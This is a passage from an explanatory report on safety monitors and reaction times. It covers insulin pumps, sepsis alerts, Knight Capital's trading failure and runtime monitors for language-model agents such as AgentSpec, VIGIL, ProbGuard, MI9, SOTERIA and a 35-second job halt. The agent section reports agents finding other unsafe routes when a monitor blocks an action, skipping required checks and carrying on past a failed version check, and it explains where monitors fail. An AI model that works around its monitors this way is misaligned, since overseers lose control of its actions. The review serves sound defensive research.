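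This makes sense for cars that differ widely in speed and surroundings, but it demands a lot of whoever reviews the argument. The general standard is a "competent and careful human driver", and Consumer Reports objects that regulators need objective criteria for measuring a car against it. It also wants independent experts to check safety cases, so that manufacturers do not certify their own claims.

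#### Recording and reporting

Every car must carry a data recorder for its automated driving. An amendment proposed in May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require camera images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. The working party adopted a later revision of the proposal, so the final details may differ. Seven seconds would have covered the whole sequence in Tempe from the first radar detection. Investigators would need other records for a fault that develops slowly, such as a sensor drifting over several minutes.

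Manufacturers also have to report collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents, unauthorised modifications and driving outside the operational design domain, according to Sandhu and colleagues. They must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Regulators can also learn from cases in which a monitor prevented a crash, because the reports cover emergency manoeuvres.

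The rules also assume that a car's software does not learn on the road in a way that changes how it drives. This helps anyone assessing a monitor, because reaction times measured in testing then apply to the same software in use. A software update can still change these times, so the manufacturer has to measure them again after each update.

Consumer Reports argues that US reports should also include the distance driven under automated control, whether the car had left its operating conditions, and whether it tried to reach a safe state. Without the distance, regulators cannot tell whether ten emergency stops happened over a thousand miles or a million. Even with it, a low rate of emergency stops could mean that a car drives well or that its monitor misses hazards, and regulators would need the recorded data to tell which.

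## Reaction times in medicine and securities trading

In medicine and securities trading, the time available to react can range from less than a millisecond, for a program checking an order, to several hours, for doctors treating an infection. Stopping is often safe only for a while. A person with type 1 diabetes becomes ill within hours without insulin, and a trading firm that stops halfway through a series of trades may still hold shares it cannot afford to keep.

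### Insulin pumps that suspend themselves

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Many wear a pump that delivers insulin under the skin at a steady background rate, and a sensor that measures glucose every few minutes. Too much insulin causes low blood glucose. According to *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, glucose that stays low for 2 to 4 hours may lead to seizures. The body's defences against low glucose are weaker at night, and a patient who is asleep or unconscious may not respond to an alarm.

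The first insulin pumps with an automatic response sounded an alarm when glucose fell below a limit and, if the patient did not respond, suspended insulin for up to two hours. Suspending insulin makes an episode of low glucose less severe but does not prevent it, because insulin already under the skin keeps lowering glucose after the pump stops. To prevent the episode, the pump has to react before glucose reaches the limit, just as a drone has to start braking before it reaches a boundary.

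Later pumps use a forecast. *Severe Hypoglycemia* describes the rule in one of them, Medtronic's MiniMed 640G. The pump suspends insulin if the current reading is within 70 mg/dl of the patient's low limit and the forecast for 30 minutes ahead is within 20 mg/dl of it. Suppose the limit is 60 mg/dl and the forecast simply extends the current trend:

| Rate of fall | Reading at which the pump suspends | Time left until 60 mg/dl |
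|---|---|---|
| 1 mg/dl per minute | 110 mg/dl | 50 minutes |
| 2 mg/dl per minute | 130 mg/dl | 35 minutes |
| 3 mg/dl per minute | 130 mg/dl | 23 minutes |

The first condition stops the pump from suspending insulin while glucose is still high, but it also leaves the least time to respond when glucose is falling fastest. NASA's Safeguard, by contrast, warns a drone earlier when it is flying fast.

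*A machine-learning approach to predict postprandial hypoglycemia* defends a 30-minute forecast as a good compromise between warning time and accuracy, since it leaves enough time to eat carbohydrate or inject glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Suspending insulin works more slowly than either, so 30 minutes leaves a pump less margin. In *Performance of a predictive algorithm in sensor-augmented pump therapy*, Abraham, de Bock and colleagues (2015) tested a 30-minute forecast after lowering people's glucose with exercise, an extra dose of insulin or a higher overnight insulin rate. The cause of the fall matters because a pump can cancel the higher rate but cannot take back a dose.

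*Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* reports a 42-night randomised trial of predictive suspension in 127 people aged 4 and over. A bedside laptop ran the forecast and controlled the pump.

| Outcome | With suspension | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Nights with a reading below 60 mg/dl, over-14s | 21% | 33% |
| Mornings above 180 mg/dl, over-14s | 27% | 21% |
| Mornings above 180 mg/dl, ages 11–14 | 42% | 32% |

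Per 100 nights, patients over 14 had 12 fewer nights with low glucose and 6 more that ended in a high morning reading. This is a good trade-off because low glucose at night can cause a seizure, while the patient can correct a high reading after waking up.

A long suspension is also dangerous, because without insulin the body produces acids called ketones, which can build up over several hours and cause ketoacidosis, which is life-threatening. The trial found no significant rise in morning ketones and no serious adverse events, although 127 people are too few to rule out rare ones.

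The pump therefore also needs a rule for restarting insulin. The 640G resumes after two hours at most, even if the patient does nothing. Tandem's Basal-IQ can resume as soon as glucose starts to rise, according to *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes*. A time limit also caps the harm from a false reading, provided that the pump cannot immediately suspend again. If it can, a faulty sensor could stop the insulin all night.

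*Utility and precision evidence of technology* found 11 studies of automatic insulin suspension, with 1,130 participants. Ten were randomised, so the evidence is stronger than for most monitors in this field. Device manufacturers funded five of the studies and supported three others in kind. Many newer systems also raise and lower the insulin rate throughout the day.

### Sepsis alerts and the clinicians who answer them

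Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Many hospitals run software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts a doctor or nurse when it is high. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. If that increase is relative, a patient's risk of death would rise from 10% to about 11% after a three-hour delay. The harm grows gradually, so there is no single moment when an alert becomes too late.

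The software only warns, because someone has to examine the patient, order tests and decide whether to give antibiotics. People therefore account for most of the reaction time. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS, a system from Johns Hopkins University, raised 31,591 alerts over 469,419 visits to five hospitals. Clinicians recorded an assessment for 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they assessed. At one hospital, the developers had followed clinicians' advice and made TREWS wait for a sign of organ trouble before alerting, accepting later alerts in return for fewer false ones.

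In a 2022 study in *Nature Medicine*, Adams, Henry and colleagues examined whether patients had better outcomes when clinicians responded promptly to sepsis alerts from TREWS. The system monitored about 590,000 patients, and the researchers analysed 6,877 with sepsis whose alert came before their first antibiotics. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

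This doesn't prove that the faster response saved those lives, because nobody randomly assigned patients to a fast or slow response. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner for patients with typical symptoms, who are easier to treat, and later for patients with several illnesses. A ward with enough staff to answer alerts quickly probably also gives better care in other ways. Statistical adjustment removes only the differences that the hospitals recorded. The study also compared early with late confirmation, so it does not show how patients would have done without TREWS.

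A randomised trial in Thailand gives firmer evidence that alerts speed up treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of sepsis patients in the trial's alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving at the emergency department, compared with about 60% under standard care. Only 3 of the 11 studies in that review measured what happened after hospitals introduced an alert; the rest tested only how well a model predicted sepsis. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments used alerts. That is also an association, but together with the Thai trial it makes it plausible that alerts benefit patients when staff act on them.

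### Alarm fatigue

Staff who receive many false alarms start to ignore alarms, including correct ones. A well-known example of this alarm fatigue involves the first sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital record software. Mirugwe (2026) writes in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* that the model missed two-thirds of cases and that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. Mirugwe takes the 13% from earlier research and attributes it to workload as well as to the model.

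Many of the model's correct alerts also came too late to help, because it was largely detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis. In an evaluation that Mirugwe cites, researchers counted only predictions made before a clinician had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model's score then fell from 87% to 53%, when guessing would score about 50%.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The second version performed better than the first at all four. To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

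| Health system | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts for each case within 12 hours | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 13% | 35 | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon | 26% | 26 | 10.3 hours |
| Emory | 25% | 22 | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 20% | 21 | 4.2 hours |

The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so the alert counts include repeat alerts for the same patient. If a nurse needed five minutes to check each alert, Michigan's staff would spend almost three hours finding one case that would develop within 12 hours.

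The lead times cover only the cases the model caught. At Emory, 40% of sepsis cases had no alert, and half of the correct alerts came at least 1.9 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, so only about 30% of cases had that much warning. Clinicians using TREWS had not assessed 27% of alerts after three hours, so a similar response at Emory would often come too late. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the analysis also left out patients who met the criteria then. They made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

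Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that blocks further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. It cut the total considerably, but most of the remaining alerts were false. Silencing can also delay a needed alert. If a nurse correctly dismisses an alert at 2 p.m. and the patient gets worse at 4 p.m., the next alert cannot come until 10 p.m. A safer rule would let a sharp rise in the patient's score end the silence early.

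Hospitals also need to test the threshold locally. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for initial evaluation, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. In Wong and colleagues' study, the score that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory. Compared with those scores, a threshold of 25 would have missed more cases in Michigan and raised more false alarms at Emory. The study did not measure whether the alerts improved survival.

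### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a trading program kept trading when it should have stopped. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out the causes of the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The program was a router, which split each customer's large order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had signaled to this function when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch for turning on the old function. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

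When the market opened, the eighth server ran the old function and kept sending small orders without recording that it had already filled the large ones. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back.

Knight had a warning almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts or linked them to any response, and staff generally did not read them.

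The controls during trading were also too weak:

- Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it.
- The account that collected the unexplained shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block any orders.
- The main risk monitor raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them by heart. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.
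- Staff had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening, but technicians tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began to run the old function too. Disconnecting the router first would have delayed customers' orders but given the technicians time to find the cause.

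Knight already had an automatic shutdown that stopped some of one trading group's strategies when losses passed a limit. In October 2011, it had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data to set live prices. Knight fixed that fault without considering whether other systems could send wrong orders. The company agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' market access.

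### Order checks, kill functions and trading halts

The fastest protection checks each order before it leaves the firm. The EU's rules for automated trading, which the UK kept after leaving the EU, require limits on an order's price, value and size and on the number of messages a firm sends. The UK text, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), published by the Financial Conduct Authority, also requires the trading system to switch off automatically after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on.

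A limit on the size of single orders would not have stopped Knight, whose trades averaged about 100 shares. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, addresses this weakness in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance that followed a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. When a program splits a large order into small ones, ESMA expects firms to add up the small orders and compare the total with the original order. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the program buys 100 at a time, the check should block the eleventh purchase.

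ESMA also distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A soft block warns the trader, who can override it. A hard block stops the order, and the trader must not be able to lift it alone or avoid it by splitting the order. The guidance also covers trading signals from neural networks and other AI models. When firms set the limits, ESMA asks them to consider the full range of signals a model might produce.

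A kill function cancels orders that a firm has sent but that have not yet been executed. The FCA text requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of these orders immediately. The firm must also know which program, trader or client each order came from, so that it can stop one faulty program and leave the others running. Knight's staff could not quickly find where their unwanted shares were coming from, because the account mixed positions from several sources.

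Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades. If a firm's program buys shares but stops before making the offsetting sale, the firm loses money when the price falls. Other traders may also depend on the firm's offers to buy and sell. The rules therefore require a firm to be able to shut down its systems without disrupting the market, and to have another way to manage its remaining orders and positions.

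Exchanges provide a slower and broader layer. In the US, each stock has a price band, which for most large companies is 5% above or below the average price over the previous five minutes. If trading stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, it pauses for five minutes. During most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index halts the whole stock market for 15 minutes. In the EU, ESMA proposed a new standard for such halts in *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification* (2025).

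These limits protect the market from sudden price changes, whoever causes them, but can miss a single firm's mistake if it doesn't move prices enough. The SEC linked Knight's trades to price moves of more than 5% in 75 of the 154 stocks. Price bands probably would not have stopped Knight from building up unwanted positions in many of the other 79.

### Five seconds for the alert, no fixed time for the remedy

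Firms must also monitor their automated trading as it happens. Article 16 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. The firm must take remedial action "as soon as possible" after the alert, including an orderly withdrawal from the market where necessary. Exchanges have the same five-second limit for their own alerts, as the FCA's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations* sets out for the UK.

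The five-second rule appears to still be in force. ESMA's 2026 guidance relies on Article 16 and mentions no change to it. In the UK, an October 2025 update changed the article on firms' annual self-assessments but not the one on real-time monitoring.

The five-second alert deadline covers only sensing and detection. The time for the remedy starts with the alert and has no fixed limit, so a firm can meet the deadline and still react too late. Knight built up $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, it would have passed its $2 million account limit within the first second.

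| Time until the orders stop | Unwanted positions at Knight's average rate |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | $12 million |
| 1 minute | $150 million |
| 5 minutes | $740 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion |

A single legal deadline for every remedy would be hard to set. A program can cancel open orders almost at once, but selling billions of dollars of shares quickly would push prices down and increase the loss. Each firm can still calculate its own deadline for stopping new orders. A firm that can afford $50 million of accidental positions, and whose program could build them at Knight's rate, has 20 seconds to stop it. If the alert takes five seconds, the remaining 15 are too few for a person to investigate, so the program has to stop automatically. Staff can then take longer to decide how to sell the shares.

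The table compares the cases in this section.

| Case | Time to harm | Reaction required | Who or what reacts | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling glucose | Often under an hour to low glucose, and 2–4 hours of low glucose before a possible seizure | Suspend insulin about half an hour ahead and resume within two hours | The pump, unless the patient acts first | High glucose, and ketones if the suspension lasts too long |
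| Sepsis | Hours, with the risk growing throughout | Examine the patient and start any treatment, preferably within an hour or two | Doctors and nurses | Staff time, unnecessary antibiotics and less attention to the next alert |
| Wrong price or size in one order | Milliseconds after release | Block the order before release | An automatic check | A delayed or lost trade |
| Runaway trading program | Seconds | Stop new orders, cancel open ones, then reduce the positions | An automatic limit or kill function, then staff | Unfinished trades and fewer offers in the market |
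| Sudden price swing | Seconds to minutes | Pause trading | The exchange | Investors cannot trade during the pause |

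## Monitoring software agents built on language models

A language model only writes text. It becomes an agent when the software around it treats some of that text as tool calls, requests to run a function such as sending an email, paying a bill or deleting a file. The software carries out each call and returns the result to the model, which then generates its next step. The natural place to check a call is just before the software carries it out, as a broker checks each order before it leaves the firm.

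### Before, during or after the action

A monitor can also check the output while the model is still writing it, or check the records afterwards.

| When the monitor checks | Delay added | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before a tool call runs | The full time of the check, for every call | The action itself |
| While the model is writing | Almost none, if the check keeps pace | The rest of the output |
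| After the call has run | None | Later actions, and any harm that people can still repair |

Suppose an agent takes six seconds to write a reply to a customer and includes someone else's account number halfway through. If the customer sees the words as the agent writes them, a check during writing can cut the reply off after three seconds, but the customer may already have read the number. Holding the reply until a check is complete prevents the disclosure, but the customer waits at least six seconds to see anything. Checking during writing helps less with tool calls, because the software cannot run a call until the model has finished writing it.

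A later check is usually enough for an action that people can undo, but a payment to an outside account needs a check before it goes through. In a task with 50 calls, a 0.2-second check on each call adds 10 seconds and a 4-second check adds more than three minutes, so it makes sense to keep slow checks for the few calls that nobody can undo.

Ferrando proves that a checkpoint keeps every completed action within a rule under four conditions. Every action must pass through the checkpoint, nothing relevant may change between the check and the action, the check must reject every call that would break the rule, and a rejection or a failed check must stop the call. Expired approvals violate the second condition. The fourth means someone has to decide beforehand what happens if the monitor crashes or takes too long. A "fail-open" checkpoint lets the call through, which may be acceptable for reading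 a public web page. A "fail-closed" checkpoint blocks it, which is better for payments.

### AgentSpec: trigger, check, enforce

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, presented an early language for writing such checks. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response to enforce. Their payment rule looks like this:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
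check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent proposes a transfer to anyone who is not a verified family member, it must pause and ask the user for approval. A transfer of $100 to the user's son Bob goes through at once, while a transfer to a new colleague called Bob needs approval. The rule would also allow a $100,000 transfer to the son, so a user who wants to limit the amount has to add another rule.

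The trigger can be a proposed action, a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of the task. If a rule lists several conditions, the response applies only when all of them are true. Each condition is a small program that returns true or false, and someone has to write it. There are four kinds of response:

- *Stop* ends the task.
- *User inspection* asks a person to allow or reject the action.
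- *Invoke action* runs an action chosen in advance, such as increasing a car's following distance.
- *Self-examination* tells the model which rule it was about to break and asks it for a different action.

Checking the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, which is very little for a coding agent whose tasks took about 25 seconds. The 1 to 3 milliseconds cover detection but not the response. Self-examination adds the time the model needs to produce another answer, and user inspection adds however long the user takes.

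The researchers tested the rules by giving a coding agent 750 instructions to write risky programs. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts, or 79%. Two of the 25 risk categories concerned bugs that turned out not to be in the agent's code. Excluding those two categories raises the share to 91%, which is consistent with the paper's headline figure of over 90%. The researchers, acting as the user, then judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run.

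In a simulated home, a robot with AgentSpec rules carried out none of the dangerous instructions, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. A simulated car obeyed traffic law in all eight test scenarios. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the kinds of risk that appeared in the tests, so these results are weaker evidence about unforeseen risks.

The researchers also asked OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, to write the rules. For the household robot, they report a precision of 95.56% (the share of alarms that were right) and a recall of 70.96% (the share of dangerous cases caught). On those figures, the rules missed 29% of the dangerous cases. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they describe the 95.56% as the share of dangerous cases stopped, which would mean the rules missed only about 4%. The higher miss rate is the safer assumption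 for anyone planning to rely on such rules. The model's rules also caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

Some of the model's rules were much too broad. Its rule to prevent harmful pouring banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Its rule against collisions made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, while the hand-written rule adjusted the distances for following and overtaking.

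### Rules that cover a whole run

An AgentSpec rule takes effect at a single event, and its conditions mostly concern the action the agent is about to take. Some violations, however, appear only across several actions. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that processes video from a car's camera. The agent must validate its estimate of the camera's movement before using it to find moving objects. In one recorded run, every call looked normal, but the agent skipped this step and validated only the final output.

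VIGIL monitors agents that use "skills", which are packages of instructions and tools, often from other companies. A language model translates a skill's written instructions into formal rules. Conventional software then turns each tool call into a record of the action, its inputs, its output and whether it succeeded. Before the next call runs, VIGIL passes these records and the rules to a constraint solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. In the camera example, the rule requires an earlier validation of the estimate and the records contain none, so they contradict the rule. VIGIL blocks the call and identifies it as the cause. If a rule requires something to happen later, VIGIL checks that rule at the end of the run.

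Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with three alternatives: AgentSpec, Progent (which gives each tool a list of permitted calls) and a language model acting as a judge. They used 152 recorded runs, 72 of which contained a violation.

| System | Violations caught, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 80 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
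| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL therefore had a recall of 95.8% and a precision of 89.6%. As in the TRAC study, a conventional program kept track of the sequence of events better than a language model did. On two other sets of tests, where a single call usually revealed the violation, VIGIL's lead over the next best system almost disappeared. A company whose rules all concern single actions would gain little from tracking sequences.

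The process took 4.38 seconds per run on average, including 4.05 seconds to translate the instructions and 0.27 seconds for the solver's check. Li and colleagues suggest storing the translated rules for each skill, which would leave a delay short enough for most office tasks.

The remaining errors came from the record of the agent's actions and the translation of the rules. In one missed violation, a script wrote an archive and deleted the original file within a single call, so the record did not show that the agent had skipped the integrity check between the two steps. In one false alarm, the translation of a rule about bulk changes to a calendar left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single appointment.

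The researchers also ran VIGIL on 216 runs with skills that companies had already published, replacing the outside tools with dummies. It raised 44 alerts, of which 34 were real violations. In one run, the instructions from the software company Databricks required the agent to stop if a program was out of date. The version check did not confirm a suitable version, but the agent carried on. Another alert revealed that NVIDIA's skills set no limit on retrying failed jobs, so an agent kept resubmitting them to expensive processors. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

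### Learning to predict risk

VIGIL blocks a call that would break a rule. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; conference version October 2026) is designed to intervene several steps earlier by learning how an agent usually behaves.

One monitoring program first records 30 runs of a task and describes each moment with a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of facts is a state. The program counts how often one state follows another. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of those cases, or 17%. The program uses these figures to calculate the chance that a run will stay safe from each state onwards. When this chance falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

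The program calculates these chances in advance, so checking the current state of a household robot takes less than 50 milliseconds. TRAC, by contrast, has to ask the model for several possible futures before each action. In tests on a simulated household robot, the choice of response mattered as much as the prediction:

| Response | Chance of staying safe below which the monitor acts | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
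|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warning in the prompt | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented almost all unsafe behaviour, but the robot completed fewer than a fifth as many tasks as before. With the warning, it completed four-fifths as many, but 14.1% of runs were still unsafe. A warning suits tasks where an occasional mistake is tolerable. If a stove is left on in an empty house, turning it off would be a better response.

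Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested the monitor on simulated driving and report warnings up to 38.66 seconds before a violation. But at the threshold that produced this figure, the monitor also flagged every safe run, and a monitor that flags every run will naturally give early warnings. At the 30% threshold, it flagged no safe runs. Its average warning times at that threshold ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across the scenarios, and in one collision scenario it gave only 0.34 seconds, too little time to brake. The predictions also rest on little data. The researchers calculate that statistically guaranteeing the predictions' accuracy would require at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for the household robot, and sometimes far more.

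### False alarms or missed violations

Generic rules that a company applies to every agent can interrupt a lot of ordinary work. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment that replayed recorded runs against such rules. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in one set of tests, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs.

False alarms are a bigger problem in everyday use than these percentages suggest, because violations are rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs contained a violation, generic rules with those error rates would catch 70 of them and raise about 2,900 false alarms. VIGIL, at its measured rates, would catch 96 and raise 990 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven would indicate a real violation. Its precision of 89.6% came from a test in which almost half the runs contained a violation.

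Developers disagree about which kind of error to accept. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, a monitoring framework from the British bank Barclays, would rather miss an occasional violation than halt legitimate work, which they consider the more expensive mistake. Stopping a trading agent halfway, for example, can leave the bank with investments unprotected against losses. MI9 therefore has four milder responses:

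1. Watch the agent more closely and ask a person to approve risky decisions.
2. Let it finish its current task but not plan a new one.
3. Take away some tools, or make them read-only.
4. Move it to an isolated environment where its tools only appear to work.

MI9 also tolerates gaps in its records. Because reports of events can arrive in the wrong order, it waits briefly and sorts them. Under some rules, a report that arrives after this wait can cause a false alarm, although the researchers maintain that it can only make MI9 miss a violation. In their example, a manager must approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds. If the manager approves in time but the report arrives late, MI9 will record a violation that never happened. Their test results also include a small number of false alarms.

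The tests are weak evidence of how MI9 would perform in a bank, because versions of Google's Gemini model wrote all 1,033 scenarios, produced the records and judged the results. MI9 detected 99.8% of the violations but blocked only about 58% of the attempts.

Strict gates make the opposite choice and block any call that they cannot show to be safe. The global guard in Zheng and colleagues' database tests, which blocked the agent after every harmless change, was an extreme case. Neither policy is right for every action. Blocking is worthwhile when:

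```
chance of violation × cost of violation
    > chance that the action is harmless × cost of a wrongful block
```

Suppose a fraudulent payment costs a company €10,000 and wrongly holding a payment costs €20 in staff time. The company should hold any payment with more than about a 0.2% chance of being fraudulent. If blocking a protective trade could cost €50,000 and the rule prevents a €500 mistake, the monitor should block a trade only when it is at least about 99% likely to be a mistake. The same company may therefore need a strict gate for payments and a lenient monitor for trades.

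### Why safe actions may not make a safe task

A monitor can block nearly all of an agent's unsafe actions, yet the agent may still fail to complete most tasks safely and correctly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment with agents that carry out customers' transactions. The monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to reach the same goal. The reviewers call this the "verifier tax". The finding comes from a single study, and the reviewers ask for others to repeat it.

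Blocking an action partway through a task can also leave the user worse off. Suppose an agent has to move a passenger to a later flight. It cancels the old booking, and the monitor then blocks the new one because the fare is above the approved limit. Every completed action obeyed the rules, but the passenger has no flight. The agent should have checked the new fare before it cancelled anything.

Blocking also cannot make an agent do something it has left out. If a rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, a monitor can only detect at the end of the run that the agent never did so.

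A monitor may prevent an agent from recovering after a blocked attempt. Ferrando distinguishes an attempted action from a completed one. If a rule forbids even attempting an action without approval, one blocked attempt counts as a permanent violation, and the monitor may then reject every later request, including approved ones. A gate that allows recovery instead checks whether the current request is permissible, given the actions the agent has completed. The log should still keep the failed attempt for auditors.

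He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, deal with these problems by checking a plan for the whole task before the agent acts. The agent writes the plan as a chart of steps and branches, such as "look up the booking; if it is less than 24 hours old, cancel it; otherwise refuse". A program verifier then tries to prove three things:

- Every tool call will receive valid inputs.
- The plan cannot get stuck halfway.
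- No path through the plan breaks a rule.

If the proof fails, the agent gets the reason and can revise the plan up to eight times. For instance, the 24-hour plan fails because the airline's rules also require checking that the passenger has not already flown.

During the task, a monitor still checks each call, because the agent may depart from its plan or the proof may be incomplete. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent sees the remaining steps of the plan and can choose a permitted one.

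The researchers tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. The table gives the share of tasks that one of these models, Claude Opus 4.6, completed without breaking a rule.

| Method | Airline bookings (50 tasks) | Retail orders (114 tasks) | Files and documents (43 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 52% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| AgentSpec | 56% | 37.7% | 9.3% |
| Soteria | 88% | 90.4% | 18.6% |

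With AgentSpec, the agent did worse than with no monitor on two of the three sets, which fits the idea of a verifier tax. Soteria had no rule violations with any model, but its monitor blocks violations of the same rules the researchers used for scoring, and they corrected and added rules while checking the results. The gain in completed tasks is therefore better evidence that a plan helps.

In the airline tests with a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, violations still occurred in 20% of tasks when the agent had a verified plan but no monitor. Adding the monitor eliminated these violations and raised the share of successful tasks from 50% to 60%.

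He and colleagues conclude that safety and usefulness need not conflict, but their results on files and documents do not fully support this. If violations are ignored, Opus finished 30.2% of those tasks without a monitor and 18.6% with Soteria. Planning also raised the cost of an airline task from $0.32 to $0.80, because the agent had to write a new plan after each customer message. The file tasks needed only one plan each, and their cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

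### Stopping a whole job within 35 seconds

A laboratory that trains and tests models may need to stop an entire job, not just one tool call. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes several layers of protection, from isolated test environments during research to monitoring after release. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company can also halt jobs centrally through a system of that name, which connects every research job in which a model produces output, including agent training and testing, and halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

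Control Room also fails closed, meaning that model output stops if the system goes down. This is reasonable for research, where most jobs can wait, but a fault could interrupt a lot of work at once.

The 35 seconds start with the decision, so they leave out the time needed to detect the problem and decide what to do. If a monitor takes one minute to raise an alarm and a person takes five minutes to assess it, the model may keep producing output for more than six and a half minutes.

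Even with an immediate decision, an agent that makes a tool call every five seconds could make seven more calls in 35 seconds, and a thousand such agents could make 7,000. A program can delete a file in a few milliseconds. Knight Capital's faulty trading added an average of about $86 million of unwanted positions every 35 seconds. Halting a model's output does not reverse completed actions, and a program the model has already started may keep running unless something else stops it.

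A 35-second halt is fast enough to limit harm that builds up over many steps, such as when a training run reinforces bad behaviour over several hours or an agent works through thousands of files. To prevent a single irreversible action, the laboratory needs a checkpoint before the call or an environment where the call cannot reach anything valuable.

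## Testing the monitor and showing compliance

A company that relies on a 35-second halt or a geofence needs evidence that it will work when needed, and more evidence where failure could do more harm. Brat and Pai recommend basing the care taken over a monitor on the worst outcome it is meant to prevent, and never taking less care over it than over the system it checks. The same geofence program therefore needs more testing for use above a stadium than for use above an empty field.

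### What to measure

| Measure | What it counts | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Violations with no alarm, or with an alarm too late for the reaction | Treating late alarms as successes |
| False-alarm rate | Harmless actions that trigger an alarm | Testing only on unusual cases, which differ from ordinary use |
| Lead time | Time from the alarm to the harm, for each violation | Reporting only the average, which hides the late alarms |
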